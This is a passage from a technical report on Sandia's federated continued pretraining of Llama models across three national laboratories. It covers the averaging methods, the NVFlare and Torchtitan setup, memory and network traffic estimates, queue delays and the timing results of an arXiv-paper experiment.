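where $\theta$ is the shared model at the start of the round, $\theta_m$ is copy $m$ after local training, and $\eta$ is now the size of the server's step. With $\eta = 1$, the new model is exactly the plain average. DiLoCo usually adds momentum, which means that part of the movement from earlier rounds carries over into the next one. Changes on which the copies agree round after round build up, while changes that keep reversing cancel out. The rule for this second step is the outer optimizer, and the rule each copy follows in its local training is the inner optimizer.

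Charles and colleagues compared DiLoCo with ordinary training, in which all processors combine their gradients at every step. DiLoCo's copies exchanged weights every 30 steps. The table gives the difference in final loss, and a negative number means DiLoCo did better.

| Model size | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
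| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

These figures suggest almost no loss of quality for three laboratories and a model with 8 or 70 billion weights. Larger models also tolerated longer gaps between exchanges, in tests of up to 300 steps. *Photon* (Sani, Iacob and colleagues, 2024) reports good results with another server-side step.

Two things limit what this means for Chandler. First, the copies in Charles and colleagues' tests all trained on parts of the same public collection of web text, so the tests did not include the drift caused by training on different collections. Second, some of the benefit came from DiLoCo's outer optimizer. DiLoCo with one copy, which involves no merging, also beat ordinary training, by 0.4 per cent at 2.4 billion weights. Plain averaging has no such gain to offset the performance lost in merging.

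Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, describe another source of error, which can arise even when the clients have the same kind of data. Language models usually train with a version of Adam, an optimizer that rescales each gradient. On its first step, Adam moves every weight by about the same distance, up if its gradient is negative and down if it is positive. Suppose two laboratories compute a gradient of 1 for some weight and the third computes −8. The average gradient is −2, so monolithic training would raise the weight by one step. In federated training, two copies lower it by a step and one raises it by a step, so averaging the copies lowers the weight by a third of a step. With Adam, even an exchange after every step would not reproduce monolithic training exactly.

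Belilovsky and colleagues found that the choice of inner optimizer matters a lot when there are many copies. They tested 8 to 96 copies, and at 96 the best optimizers showed up to 6 per cent less degradation than existing methods. Those optimizers spread the random variation in a copy's changes evenly over all directions, so no single direction dominates the error in the average. The laboratories have three copies, so they have less to gain from changing the inner optimizer.

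No public source shows that Chandler uses a proximal term, drift correction or an outer optimizer. Carlson's slides mention only aggregation and federated averaging, and Sandia Lab News says the weights are "averaged together". The team may have tried these methods without reporting them, or seen no need for them with three copies and a good starting model.

### Swarm learning and the move to a server

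Carlson and Siefert were using swarm learning when they presented the project in September 2025. In their abstract in NVIDIA's conference programme, they called it "a robust solution" to the restrictions on sharing documents. By August 2026, Carlson reported that the team was using federated averaging for its larger models.

*Client Controlled Workflows*, part of the documentation for NVFlare, the software the project uses, describes a swarm round. One client loads the initial model, picks a client at random to do the averaging, and sends the weights to everyone. The clients train as usual, then send their results directly to the chosen client. That client computes the average, picks its successor at random, and sends out the new model. After the last round, the clients work out which of them has the best result and distribute it. The server only monitors the job and stops it if a client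 crashes or makes no progress.

This design is meant to keep the weights, which can contain sensitive information, away from a server that the clients may not trust. The laboratories can still receive each other's weights, because whichever one does the averaging is sent the other two laboratories' separate copies. If the software picks among all three at random, each laboratory has a 96 per cent chance of doing the averaging at least once in eight rounds. With federated averaging, only the server receives the separate copies, and the laboratories get back the merged model.

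The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the change should not affect the quality of the model. It is unclear which arrangement produced the prototype announced in December 2025. Sandia Lab News reports that the updated weights are "sent to the other labs" after averaging. This fits a swarm in which one laboratory has just computed the average, but it is weak evidence because the article was written for general readers.

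Carlson says the project made the change because of limited memory. Whichever machine does the averaging must hold several copies of the model, and in a swarm that can be any of the clients. The project's clients run on login nodes, the machines through which users reach a supercomputer. Their memory is limited and shared with other users, so the node with the least memory of the three sets the limit for the whole swarm. With federated averaging, only the server needs a lot of memory. NVFlare now uses less memory than it did, and Carlson says memory is no longer a bottleneck.

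### How much memory one copy needs

Carlson's slides put one copy of Llama 3.1 70B at about 130 GB and give the number format as float32, which takes 32 bits, or 4 bytes, per weight. These two statements don't fit together. According to mlx-community's *Meta-Llama-3.1-70B-bf16*, a converted version of the model that anyone can download, it has 70.6 billion weights:

- at 4 bytes per weight, 70.6 billion × 4 = 282 GB
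- at 2 bytes per weight, 70.6 billion × 2 = 141 GB

The figure on the slides is therefore right for 16-bit weights. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) also gives 140 GB for that format. The small remaining difference probably comes from units. Many programs count a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes, about 7 per cent more than a billion, and 141 GB is 131 of these larger units.

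The label may be a mistake, or the software may store the weights in 16 bits and convert them to 32 for the averaging. The conversion would require up to twice as much memory per copy as the slides suggest. A machine that holds three incoming copies and the result needs about 565 GB with 16-bit weights and 1,130 GB with 32-bit ones. If the program instead adds each copy to a running total as it arrives, the machine needs to hold only two copies at a time, or 282 GB in 16 bits. Four 16-bit copies of the 8-billion-weight Llama take only about 64 GB, which explains why swarm learning was a problem only for the larger models.

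The number format can also affect what the merged model learns. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format of the downloadable version, values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If a laboratory's training moves a weight by less than half that, rounding to 16 bits can erase the change before the server receives it. Continued pretraining makes many small changes, so each exchange could lose some of what a laboratory's copy had learned. Sending 32-bit weights would avoid this but double the traffic.

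Some of the remedies for drift would need still more memory. *SCAFFOLD*'s correction requires extra lists of numbers, each as long as the model, on both the clients and the server. Momentum in an outer optimizer requires one such list on the machine that does the averaging. For the 70-billion-weight Llama, each list would take at least another 141 GB at 16 bits per number.

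## Running one training job across three supercomputing sites

Most of each round consists of training copies of the model on three supercomputers, which have different operators, job queues and firewalls, and getting the resulting weights to one place to be averaged. The project relies on two open-source tools for this. NVIDIA's NVFlare coordinates the laboratories and moves the weights between them, and Meta's Torchtitan trains the model on many processors inside each laboratory.

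### One round, step by step

Users reach a supercomputer through its login nodes, but their work runs on compute nodes, which hold the processors and usually accept no connections from outside. A scheduler queues jobs and assigns them compute nodes as nodes become free. The project's machines use two schedulers: Slurm, which is common on supercomputers, and Flux, which Livermore developed.

Carlson's system diagram has the NVFlare server at Sandia and a client on a login node at each of the three laboratories, including Sandia. With federated averaging, a round goes roughly like this:

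1. The server sends the current merged weights to each client.
2. The client hands them to ScriptRunner, the part of NVFlare that runs a user's own training script. The script submits a job to Slurm or Flux.
3. The job waits until the scheduler finds enough free compute nodes.
4. Torchtitan loads the weights, trains on that laboratory's documents, and saves the new weights.
5. The client sends the new weights to the server.
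6. When all three sets have arrived, the server averages them and starts the next round.

The diagram doesn't show how the weights get from the compute nodes back to the login node. The usual way is to write them to a disk that both can read.

NVFlare only needs each laboratory to return weights in an agreed format, so the laboratories can use different processors and schedulers. In their abstract for NVIDIA's 2025 conference, Carlson and Siefert called this a "modular training backend" and said that each laboratory could use the training software it preferred. They also put the whole workflow in containers, which package a program with the libraries it depends on, so that the same versions run at every site.

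NVIDIA has since built some of this into NVFlare. NVIDIA's *Slurm Job Launcher* describes a version in which a long-running process on the login node submits the Slurm jobs itself. At sites that don't let compute nodes open a network connection even to their own login node, the nodes can exchange messages with it through files on a shared disk.

### Getting through the firewalls

A firewall typically blocks connections that start outside a site and allows approved ones that start inside. In NVFlare, the clients always start the connection to the server. NVIDIA's *Brev Kubernetes Helm Deployment*, a guide to running the software in a commercial cloud, confirms that a basic client needs outbound access to one port on the server and no inbound port. Los Alamos and Livermore can therefore join without opening their firewalls to incoming federated traffic. British hospitals have the same problem,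 and a talk at NVIDIA's 2026 conference described a federated system for them that also uses only outbound connections.

Sandia still has to accept connections from the other laboratories. For this the project uses local port forwarding, an option in SSH, the standard program for secure remote login. A researcher on Livermore's login node, for example, logs in to Sandia and sets SSH to listen on a port of the Livermore machine. SSH encrypts whatever arrives at that port and forwards it to the NVFlare server at Sandia, so the NVFlare client can connect to a port on its own machine as if the server were there. Staff at supercomputer centres routinely use such tunnels. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, for instance, recommends one for viewing a dashboard that runs on a login node.

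Sandia's firewall treats the connection as an ordinary SSH login by an approved user, so the laboratories can keep their existing accounts and security checks. The arrangement became simpler during the project because NVFlare now needs one port instead of two, according to NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.7.0*. Swarm learning fits the tunnels less well because its clients send weights to each other, which requires either more tunnels or a relay through Sandia.

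Argonne's researchers solved the same problem with Globus, a service that many research computing centres already use to run jobs and move files. Its job service limits messages to 10 MB, so Li and colleagues sent the weights separately, through machines that the centres reserve for large transfers. These are faster than login nodes and don't get in other users' way. But the researchers had to set up access at each centre with that centre's own credentials, and some centres don't allow outside credentials to start jobs. Globus also depends on a coordinating service outside the laboratories, which would be awkward for a machine on a restricted network, whereas SSH needs nothing new.

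Tunnels control who can connect, but not what a connected participant can do. NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.7.2* lists a fix for a flaw, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, that let any authenticated participant run code on the server that does the averaging. The participants in this project are all weapons laboratories, so one is unlikely to attack another, but an intruder who had taken over a login node at one laboratory could have used the flaw to get into a second.

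### Dividing a model among processors

Training a model takes far more memory than storing it. For each weight, the software typically keeps the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages used by the Adam optimizer, all as 32-bit numbers. That makes 16 bytes per weight, or about 1,130 GB for the 70-billion-weight Llama, before counting any intermediate results. A standard NVIDIA H100 processor has 80 GB of memory. Glenn K. Lockwood's *El Capitan* lists 512 GB for a node with four AMD MI300As, or 128 GB each. Training the model therefore takes at least 15 H100s or nine MI300As.

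Torchtitan can divide the work in four ways, which Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *TorchTitan*, describe:

- Data parallelism gives each processor different texts. In Torchtitan's version, each processor also stores only a share of the weights. It collects the rest from the others one layer at a time and discards them after use.
- Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer, so that several processors work on the same text together. They have to exchange partial results in every layer and wait for one another.
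- Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different groups of processors, like stations on an assembly line. Less data has to move, but some processors stand idle while the line fills and empties.
- Context parallelism splits one long text into stretches. It allowed an 8-billion-weight Llama to train on texts of 262,144 tokens on eight H100s, though each processor handled only 548 tokens a second, compared with 3,890 for texts an eighth as long.

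Combining the methods multiplies their degrees, so eight-way data parallelism with eight-way tensor parallelism takes 64 processors. Liang and colleagues recommend starting with data parallelism, which is often enough for up to 512 processors. Carlson's team was still evaluating context parallelism in August 2026. The arXiv papers average about 16,000 tokens, so most would not need it.

### Two makes of processor

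The training software had to run on both Nvidia and AMD chips because Sandia and Los Alamos have Nvidia H100s, while Livermore's El Capitan uses AMD MI300As. Each manufacturer has its own low-level software, but Torchtitan is written in PyTorch, a widely used programming library with versions for both. The server can average copies of the model trained on either make of chip because the weights are the same kind of file.

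Carlson reports how fast continued pretraining of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model ran on 16 nodes of each kind. The last column shows results from a test by Meta's engineers for comparison.

| | H100, Carlson | MI300A, Carlson | H100, Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 64 | 64 | 256 |
| Data parallelism | 8-way | 64-way | 32-way |
| Tensor parallelism | 8-way | none | 8-way |
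| Texts per data-parallel group at a time | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Tokens per second per processor | 390.6 | 637.8 | 897 |

The MI300As were 63 per cent faster, but the settings differed so much that this is weak evidence about the processors. The 64 H100s were spread over 16 nodes, four per node, so each tensor-parallel group of eight spanned two nodes and had to send partial results across the network in every layer. Liang and colleagues advise keeping tensor parallelism inside one node, and their own nodes had eight H100s each. The H100s also handled only eight texts per step, against 64 for the MI300As, so fixed overhead took up a larger share of each step. Meta's run had larger batches and did part of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster.

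The team probably chose these settings because each processor had 128 GB of memory, which allowed them to use data parallelism alone. In the Argonne experiments, Li and colleagues used 64 nodes of the Perlmutter supercomputer and processed about 250 samples a second on NVIDIA A100s with 40 GB of memory, compared with about 1,200 on A100s with 80 GB. The smaller memory had forced them to use a setting with much more communication.

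At the speeds Carlson reports, 64 H100s process about 25,000 tokens a second and 64 MI300As about 41,000. One pass through the 2 billion tokens of arXiv papers would take 22 hours on the H100s and 14 on the MI300As, not counting time spent starting up, saving or waiting. In a federated run with equal shares, the MI300A sites would finish each round first and wait. Giving the H100 site more nodes would reduce that wait, since Carlson reports that the software scales well for the 8-billion-weight Llama on up to 32 nodes of either kind. In Meta's tests of that model, going from 8 to 128 H100s reduced the speed per processor by only 1 per cent.

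### What ran on El Capitan

NVIDIA's *Industry Use Cases*, a page of NVFlare's documentation, reports that the Chandler prototype ran on El Capitan. The page cites an earlier Sandia Lab News article and a talk by Carlson and Siefert. The article doesn't support the claim. In it, Siefert says that Torchtitan, the training software, scaled well on both makes of processor, "including results on Livermore's El Capitan", but that software can be tested on one machine without any federation. The talk's abstract doesn't mention any machine by name.

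Carlson names Hops, El Dorado and RZAdams as the machines for his federated runs. Hops, which has H100s, and El Dorado are both at Sandia. El Dorado is smaller than El Capitan but has an identical architecture, according to Sandia Lab News' *Sandia’s El Dorado supercomputer ranked 20th fastest in world* (2024). MEA Tech Watch lists RZAdams as another sibling of El Capitan, built for Livermore. Software that works on the siblings should work on El Capitan with little change, so the team didn't need to occupy the largest machine for federated tests. Most likely, the researchers measured Torchtitan's scaling on El Capitan and ran the federated jobs elsewhere, and NVIDIA's page conflated the two.

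None of the three machines is at Los Alamos. In the runs Carlson timed, a second Sandia machine apparently took Los Alamos's place and used Los Alamos's third of the public papers. Sandia Lab News reports that researchers at all three laboratories opened remote access and started the client and server processes for the prototype, so Los Alamos did take part at some stage. But the timed runs linked only Sandia and Livermore.

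### How much traffic a run creates

In each round of federated averaging, every client downloads the model once and uploads it once. Eight rounds with three clients make 48 transfers. For the 70-billion-weight Llama in 16-bit numbers, that comes to

$$8 \times 3 \times 2 \times 141\ \text{GB} \approx 6.8\ \text{TB}$$

A third of this data stays inside Sandia because one of the clients is there. The other 4.5 TB passes between laboratories. This is an estimate for a complete run, and Carlson's team had not yet completed one with the largest model as of August 2026.

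The 2 billion tokens of arXiv papers, by contrast, are about 8 GB of plain text, at four characters per token. The federated run moves more than 800 times as much data as copying all the papers to one place would. Federated learning often reduces traffic when the data are large, such as video or telescope output, but it increases traffic with documents. The only reason to accept the extra traffic is that the documents can't be moved.

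Even so, the amount is manageable. At 1 gigabit per second, one copy takes 19 minutes, and each client spends five hours of the run on transfers. At 10 gigabits per second, it spends half an hour. Real speeds vary with the route. When Li and colleagues sent out a 13-billion-weight model, transfer speeds at the fastest and slowest sites differed by nearly 200 MB per second.

At first, the software was a bigger problem than the network. NVFlare sends messages through the gRPC library, which limits each one to 2 GB, about a seventieth of the size of the largest Llama. NVIDIA's *Efficient Federated Learning in the Era of LLMs* explains how successive versions of NVFlare got around this limit and then reduced the size of the messages and the memory needed to send them.

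Native tensor transfer lets the server and client exchange PyTorch's own arrays without converting them, according to NVIDIA's *What's New*. Until version 2.6, the link between them carried only arrays in the format of NumPy, an older Python library for numerical work, and by default the numbers had 32 bits. A model with 16-bit weights therefore doubled in size before it left the machine. The old conversion may explain the "float32" label on Carlson's slides.

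Message quantization goes further by rounding each weight more coarsely, to 16, 8 or 4 bits, before sending it. The receiver converts the weights back, so training and averaging still use the original precision. The percentages below are NVIDIA's, for a model with about 1 billion weights, and the other columns apply them to the largest Llama.

| Bits per weight | Share of 32-bit size | One copy of the 70-billion model | 48 transfers |
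|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 100% | 282 GB | 13.6 TB |
| 16 | 50% | 141 GB | 6.8 TB |
| 8 | 25% | 71 GB | 3.4 TB |
| 4 | 14% | 40 GB | 1.9 TB |

The 4-bit messages are slightly larger than an eighth of the full size because they include scale factors, which the receiver needs to restore the weights. In NVIDIA's fine-tuning experiments, quantization did not noticeably change the training loss curve. Continued pretraining could be more sensitive to it. A 4-bit number can have only 16 values, so a small change to a weight may disappear in the rounding or come out much too large. Carlson lists quantization among the features that helped the project but does not give the number of bits.

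Streaming saves memory instead of traffic. To send a model in the ordinary way, NVFlare prepared a second full copy, so a 140 GB model took up 280 GB. Container streaming prepares one piece at a time, usually no more than 1 GB, which brings the total down to 141 GB. File streaming reads the weights from disk in small chunks and need not load the model at all. NVIDIA measured all three methods by sending a 1-billion-weight model once:

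| Method | Peak memory | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.4 GB | 47 s |
| Container streaming | 23.3 GB | 50 s |
| File streaming | 19.2 GB | 170 s |

File streaming takes more than three times as long but uses the least memory, and Carlson credits it with a "significant memory reduction". On the shared login nodes, a slow transfer does less harm than one that fills the memory. NVIDIA measured a further memory reduction of 20 to 50 per cent in later versions of NVFlare, using a 5 GB model and four clients. NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.8.0* describes a new option for the server to keep arriving copies on disk until it averages them.

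### NVFlare, Flower and APPFL

The team also tried two other open-source packages, Flower (from a company of the same name) and APPFL (Advanced Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning, from Argonne). Carlson reports that the developers of all three packages responded quickly to early trouble with the size of language models. In August 2026 he still found communication in Flower and APPFL "somewhat slow" and said NVFlare had been the project's "main workhorse", though the evaluation was not over. He gives no measurements, and by then the team had spent far more time on NVFlare than on the others, working directly with NVIDIA to improve it.

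Both alternatives have been used to train language models. Flower (2025) reports more than a year of public demonstrations of Photon, its system for training language models across distant sites. Sani and colleagues used Photon to train models of up to 7 billion weights from scratch, whereas Chandler's team started from models that were already trained. *Secure Federated Learning Across Heterogeneous Cloud and High-Performance Computing Resources* describes how APPFL fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on a mix of cloud machines and supercomputers. APPFL later ran on four of the Department of Energy's largest computers at once, which the department's *First Cross-Facility Federated Learning Deployment on DOE Leadership-Class Supercomputers* (2025) presents as a first.

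Li and colleagues, who built their system on APPFL, argue that NVFlare was designed mainly for clouds and companies and does not account for the constraints of supercomputers, such as job queues. NVIDIA's Slurm launcher addresses part of that criticism. At NVIDIA's 2026 conference, a British team described running NVFlare on Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer. The choice of package matters less than it used to, because programs written for Flower can now run on NVFlare unchanged.

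### What went wrong

Torchtitan caused several of the problems that Carlson lists. Meta was still changing it often, and the team found it hard to keep a working version. The team also could not reliably save the model or convert it between formats. Training timed out frequently on the MI300As.

Unreliable saving is a bigger problem in federated training. Torchtitan splits a saved model among the processors that trained it, but the server needs one ordinary set of weights. Each site therefore has to convert the model at the start and end of every round. An eight-round run with three sites needs 48 conversions, compared with about two for monolithic training.

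Timeouts can occur when the processors in a job combine their results, because every processor has to take part. If one has crashed or fallen behind, the others wait until a timer stops the whole job. Liang and colleagues describe a tool in Torchtitan that records each of these exchanges and shows which processor failed to join. Carlson does not give the cause of the MI300A timeouts, but he reports no timeouts on the H100s, so the fault may lie in AMD's communication software or in how Torchtitan uses it.

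NVFlare's own timers were too short for large models. By default, a training process waited 60 seconds for the server to acknowledge its result. If the server had to receive the whole 70-billion-weight model before acknowledging the result, the link would need to carry 2.4 GB per second to meet that limit. NVIDIA now recommends 30 minutes for models of this kind. Each retry after a failed transfer also used to keep another copy of the model in memory, and retries were unlimited.

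If each local job had a 95 per cent chance of finishing, the chance that all 24 jobs in an eight-round run would finish is 0.95²⁴, or 29 per cent. Some failures come from hardware. Li and colleagues reserved 64 nodes on the Polaris supercomputer, but one broke down and they ran with 63. A long run therefore needs a reliable way to restart from the last good round. Carlson concludes that the packages must keep a "persistent training state" for the whole process, which would include the merged weights, the round number and what each client had finished. In the Slurm version of NVFlare, jobs can keep running after the process on the login node crashes, and NVIDIA requires an operator to check for them before anyone restarts the same job.

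### The case for asynchronous training

Carlson's last complaint is that the server and clients have to stay in constant contact, although they are "only actually doing anything a very small percentage of the time". For most of a round, the compute nodes are training or the job is in a queue, and the programs on the login nodes wait. If a tunnel drops or an administrator restarts a login node during that time, the run can fail even though the training was going well. Reinforcement learning makes such failures more likely because each round takes longer. Carlson suggests "an asynchronous model or relaxed synchronization requirements".

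The smaller fix changes only how the clients and server communicate. A client could download the weights, disconnect, and reconnect to send its result when the job finished. The server would still wait for all three copies before averaging them, so the merged model would be exactly the same.

A fully asynchronous server doesn't wait. In a method called FedAsync, it mixes in each copy as soon as it arrives:

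$$w_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,w_k$$

Here $w$ is the server's current model, $w_k$ is the copy from client $k$, and $\alpha$ is the weight that the server gives to that copy. No laboratory waits for another, but the copies can be out of date. If Livermore's job sits in a queue while the other sites finish three rounds each, its copy lacks their recent updates, and mixing it in partly undoes them. The server can reduce the damage by using a smaller $\alpha$ for older copies, but it then learns less from Livermore.

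Li and colleagues compared four methods on four supercomputers, using two nodes on each and the normal job queues. FedBuff waits for a few copies of the model and then averages them. FedCompass adjusts the amount of local training to each machine's speed, so that the copies arrive at about the same time. After 17,000 seconds, FedCompass had the lowest loss, 4.5 per cent below plain federated averaging, 12.9 per cent below FedBuff and 19.3 per cent below FedAsync. Plain averaging waits for every copy, and it still had a lower loss than FedBuff and FedAsync, which don't.

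The asynchronous methods gave too much influence to whichever machine returned results most often. Under FedBuff, the Frontier supercomputer contributed 17 of the 40 local training rounds and Aurora only five, although Aurora had 16 times as many training examples. In a trilab version, the laboratory with the shortest queue would have the most influence on the merged model. Newer methods may reduce the problem. The Department of Energy's *FedQueue* (2026) describes a method that predicts how long jobs will wait, and reports 20.5 per cent lower test loss than existing methods on the same four machines.

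NVFlare includes an asynchronous method based on FedBuff, but NVIDIA built it for phones and other small devices that join and leave at will. The three laboratories take part in every round, so they need it less. Letting clients disconnect while they train would prevent the failures Carlson describes, and queue times would not affect how much each laboratory's documents influence the model.

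## What the training runs showed

The project's only published results come from an experiment on the public arXiv papers. They show how long federated training took, but not how good the trained models were.

### The arXiv experiment

Carlson's team divided the papers among the three laboratories. Sandia's 41,472 examples, presumably one per paper, are 33 per cent of the total but contain 35 per cent of the roughly 2 billion tokens.

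A single file may explain the difference. Carlson gives the size of the largest example as "40 million", both for the full set and for Sandia's part. If the unit is tokens, the file makes up 2 per cent of the whole set, and without it Sandia's share would be close to a third. No paper is that long, so the file is probably a table of data or a drawing stored as text among a paper's source files, and a language model would learn very little from it.

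For each size of Llama, the team set out to train three models:

- a monolithic model, on all the papers at one site
- a Sandia-only model, on Sandia's part
- a federated model, on all three parts, with an exchange of weights in each of eight rounds

The Sandia-only model shows what one laboratory can achieve alone. Every run was continued pretraining for two epochs. Carlson notes that the total number of training steps in the federated runs was equivalent to that in ordinary training. He must mean the combined steps of all three clients, so each client did about a third of the work. The federated runs finished sooner than the monolithic run, which would have been impossible if each client had done as many steps as that run.

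Carlson lists Hops and El Dorado at Sandia and RZAdams at Livermore for the federated runs, but no machine at Los Alamos. Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *From Pilots to Production*, describe a wider deployment that includes H100 machines at Los Alamos, and they thank a Los Alamos researcher for helping to develop the trilab model. Both accounts can be right if the Los Alamos machines took part in other runs. The timed runs involved only two laboratories, so they may understate the delays in a run across all three.

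### How long the runs took

The table gives Carlson's times in hours. The last column shows the ideal time for a federated run, which is a third of the monolithic time. This assumes that three equally fast sites share the work equally and lose no time between rounds.

| Model | Processors | Monolithic | Sandia only | Federated | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4 MI300As | 20 | 7 | 11 | 6.7 |
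| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 H100s | 45 | 15 | 28 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64 MI300As | 38 | 12 | unfinished | 12.7 |

The largest model took less time than the middle one because it had 16 times as many processors.

Federated training was 1.8 times as fast as monolithic training for the smallest model and 1.6 times as fast for the 8-billion-weight model, compared with an ideal of three times. The Sandia-only runs used a third of the papers and took about a third of the monolithic time, so the extra time in the federated runs must have come from working in rounds with other sites. The federated runs took longer than the Sandia-only runs by 30 minutes per round for the smallest model and 98 minutes per round for the 8-billion-weight model.

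Carlson notes that the federated times "can include time in queue". If each round starts a new job at each site, as his system diagram suggests, the longest of the three waits delays all three sites. Sending the weights explains little of the lost time. One copy of the 8-billion-weight model takes up 16 GB in 16-bit numbers, and a round needs three downloads and three uploads. At 1 gigabit per second, these would take 13 minutes even if done one after another. The rest of the 98 minutes must have gone to queueing, loading and converting the model, slower processors, and perhaps repeating jobs that had timed out. Carlson gives no breakdown, so the times don't show how fast the method would be on idle machines.

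The processors are also not quite comparable. Hops has H100s and the other two machines have MI300As, so the processors Carlson lists for each model cannot be those of all three clients. They are probably the ones used in the monolithic and Sandia-only runs. The difference should not matter much, since Kotevska and colleagues found that the two makes trained the 8-billion-weight Llama at similar speeds.

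A simple formula separates the two parts of a federated run:

$$T_{\text{fed}} \approx s\,T_{\text{mono}} + R\,d$$

Here $T_{\text{mono}}$ is the time for a monolithic run, $s$ is the largest share of the data at any one site, $R$ is the number of rounds, and $d$ is the time lost in each round. For the 8-billion-weight model, a third of 45 hours, plus eight delays of 1.6 hours each, gives the 28 hours Carlson reports.

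The 70-billion-weight federated run would be faster than the 38-hour monolithic run only if the delay stayed below about three and a quarter hours per round. Six consecutive transfers of 141 GB would take up 1.9 hours of that at 1 gigabit per second, or 11 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. Whether federated training saves time at this size therefore depends heavily on the network and the queues.

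Even without federation, the monolithic run took 38 hours to make two passes through the papers. At the speed Carlson measured for the largest model on 64 MI300As, that should take 27 hours. Saving the model and restarting after timeouts could account for much of the difference.

For the laboratories' internal documents, $s$ will be larger than a third because the archives are uneven. If one laboratory had half the text, a federated run would take at least half as long as a monolithic one. But nobody can do a monolithic run on these documents, so speed is not the reason to use federated training. The hours are useful mainly for estimating how much computing time each retraining would take.

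### Less time, more processors

A federated run can finish sooner and still use more computing. If the processor numbers in Carlson's list apply to each site, the monolithic 8-billion-weight run used 4 processors for 45 hours, or 180 processor-hours, and the federated run had 12 processors available. The next table shows how many processor-hours the federated run used, depending on whether the sites released the processors between rounds or kept them for the whole run.

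| Model | Monolithic | Federated, given back | Federated, kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 80 | 84 | 132 |
| 8B | 180 | 180 | 336 |

The "given back" column assumes that each site trains for as long as the Sandia-only run did. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because processors are also occupied while the software loads and saves the model. The "kept" column gives upper limits of 65 per cent more than monolithic training for the smaller model and 87 per cent more for the larger.

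Wright, Day and colleagues (2026), in *Placing the Control Plane*, show how much time a machine can waste by keeping its processors while it waits for others. They used NVFlare and Flower to train a small image-recognition network across three British supercomputers. Two of the machines finished each round's training in a few seconds. The third had only ordinary processors and needed about nine minutes. Meanwhile the other two sat idle but kept using up node-hours. The laboratories' machines are much better matched, so they would waste a smaller share of their time.

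If the sites release their processors between rounds, they have to queue for them again each time. Wright and colleagues could not yet run the training this way with the standard software. They note that it may be unavoidable in long runs, because many supercomputers limit how long one job can last. On Isambard-AI, one of the British machines, the limit is 24 hours, so neither a 28-hour federated run nor the 45-hour monolithic run could fit into one job.

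### What queues do to a federated run

Waiting in the queue can take longer than training. On Polaris, an Argonne supercomputer, Li and colleagues found that past jobs of 64 or more nodes had waited a median of over 100 hours. For their largest experiment, they therefore reserved nodes at all four sites in advance. They do not consider this practical for regular use because it took so much coordination with the operators.

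Chandler's runs needed much smaller jobs. Four processors fit in one node, and 64 MI300As fit in 16. The Department of Energy's *FedQueue* gives waiting times for two-node jobs on the same four supercomputers. The median wait ranged from 8 minutes on Polaris to 17 on Aurora, and the longest tenth of waits exceeded 20 to 28 minutes, depending on the site. If the weapons laboratories' queues are similar, waiting could explain most of the half hour per round that the 1-billion-weight run lost, but only a small part of the 98 minutes per round that the 8-billion-weight run lost, unless the machines were much busier during that run.

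The Department of Energy's FedQueue method tries to plan around the waits. The server averages on a fixed timer and gives each site only as much work as it is likely to finish before the next deadline. The time for training at a site is

$$J = T - \hat{q} - \delta$$

where $T$ is the length of a round, $\hat{q}$ is the predicted wait and $\delta$ is a safety margin. After each job, the server adjusts its prediction towards the actual wait. If a copy of the model arrives late, the server includes it in the next average with a lower weight, two thirds of the normal one in the recommended setting.

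The length of the round greatly affects how much time is left for training. Aurora's median wait was 1,016 seconds, which leaves about two minutes in a 20-minute round with a one-minute margin, and 21 minutes in a 40-minute round with a two-minute margin.

The researchers tested both settings on the chemistry questions from Li and colleagues' study, with 17,000 seconds for each method:

| Method | Seconds to reach a loss of 0.6 | Final loss |
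|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 9,502 | 0.455 |
| FedCompass | 7,270 | 0.435 |
| FedQueue, 20-minute rounds | 7,216 | 0.395 |
| FedQueue, 40-minute rounds | 5,331 | 0.366 |

FedQueue started more slowly than federated averaging because it first had to learn how long the queues were. Of 44 jobs, 12 missed their deadline, but none was more than one round late. The researchers report an improvement of 20.5 per cent, which matches the average improvement over four older methods across both settings. Compared with plain federated averaging, which Chandler uses, FedQueue lowered the loss by 13 per cent in one setting and 20 per cent in the other.

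The comparison may not be entirely fair. The final loss for FedCompass is the same, to four decimal places, as in Li and colleagues' earlier study, so the results for the older methods probably come from those earlier runs, when the queues may have been longer or shorter. In a simulation, which avoids this problem, FedQueue trained a small digit-recognising network to its target accuracy 37 per cent sooner than federated averaging. Kotevska and colleagues quote 60 per cent against all the older methods, but that was the gain over the slowest, FedAsync.

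FedQueue would only partly suit the three laboratories. It lets a site with a long queue train less in each round, so that site needs more rounds to cover its documents. Chandler's runs were meant to cover every document twice. If Los Alamos had the largest archive and the longest queue, the other two laboratories would still have to wait for it or accept a model trained on less of Los Alamos's text.

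### The missing quality scores

The arXiv experiment was meant to test whether a federated model is as good as a monolithic one. The team has trained all the models it needs for this comparison for the two smaller Llamas, but Carlson's slides contain no losses or test scores for any of them. His only comment on model quality is that reinforcement learning improved it.

In September 2026, Kotevska and colleagues reported only training speed for the trilab runs. They referred readers to Carlson's slides, the September 2025 talk and Sandia Lab News for the underlying evaluation, but the slides, the article and the talk's published abstract contain no scores.

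A useful test would measure the loss of four models on papers that none of them had trained on: the original Llama, the Sandia-only model, the federated model and the monolithic model. Comparing the federated model with the monolithic one would show how much merging hurts performance. Comparing the federated model with the Sandia-only one would show how much Sandia gains from its partners, and comparing the trained models with the original Llama would show whether the extra training helped.

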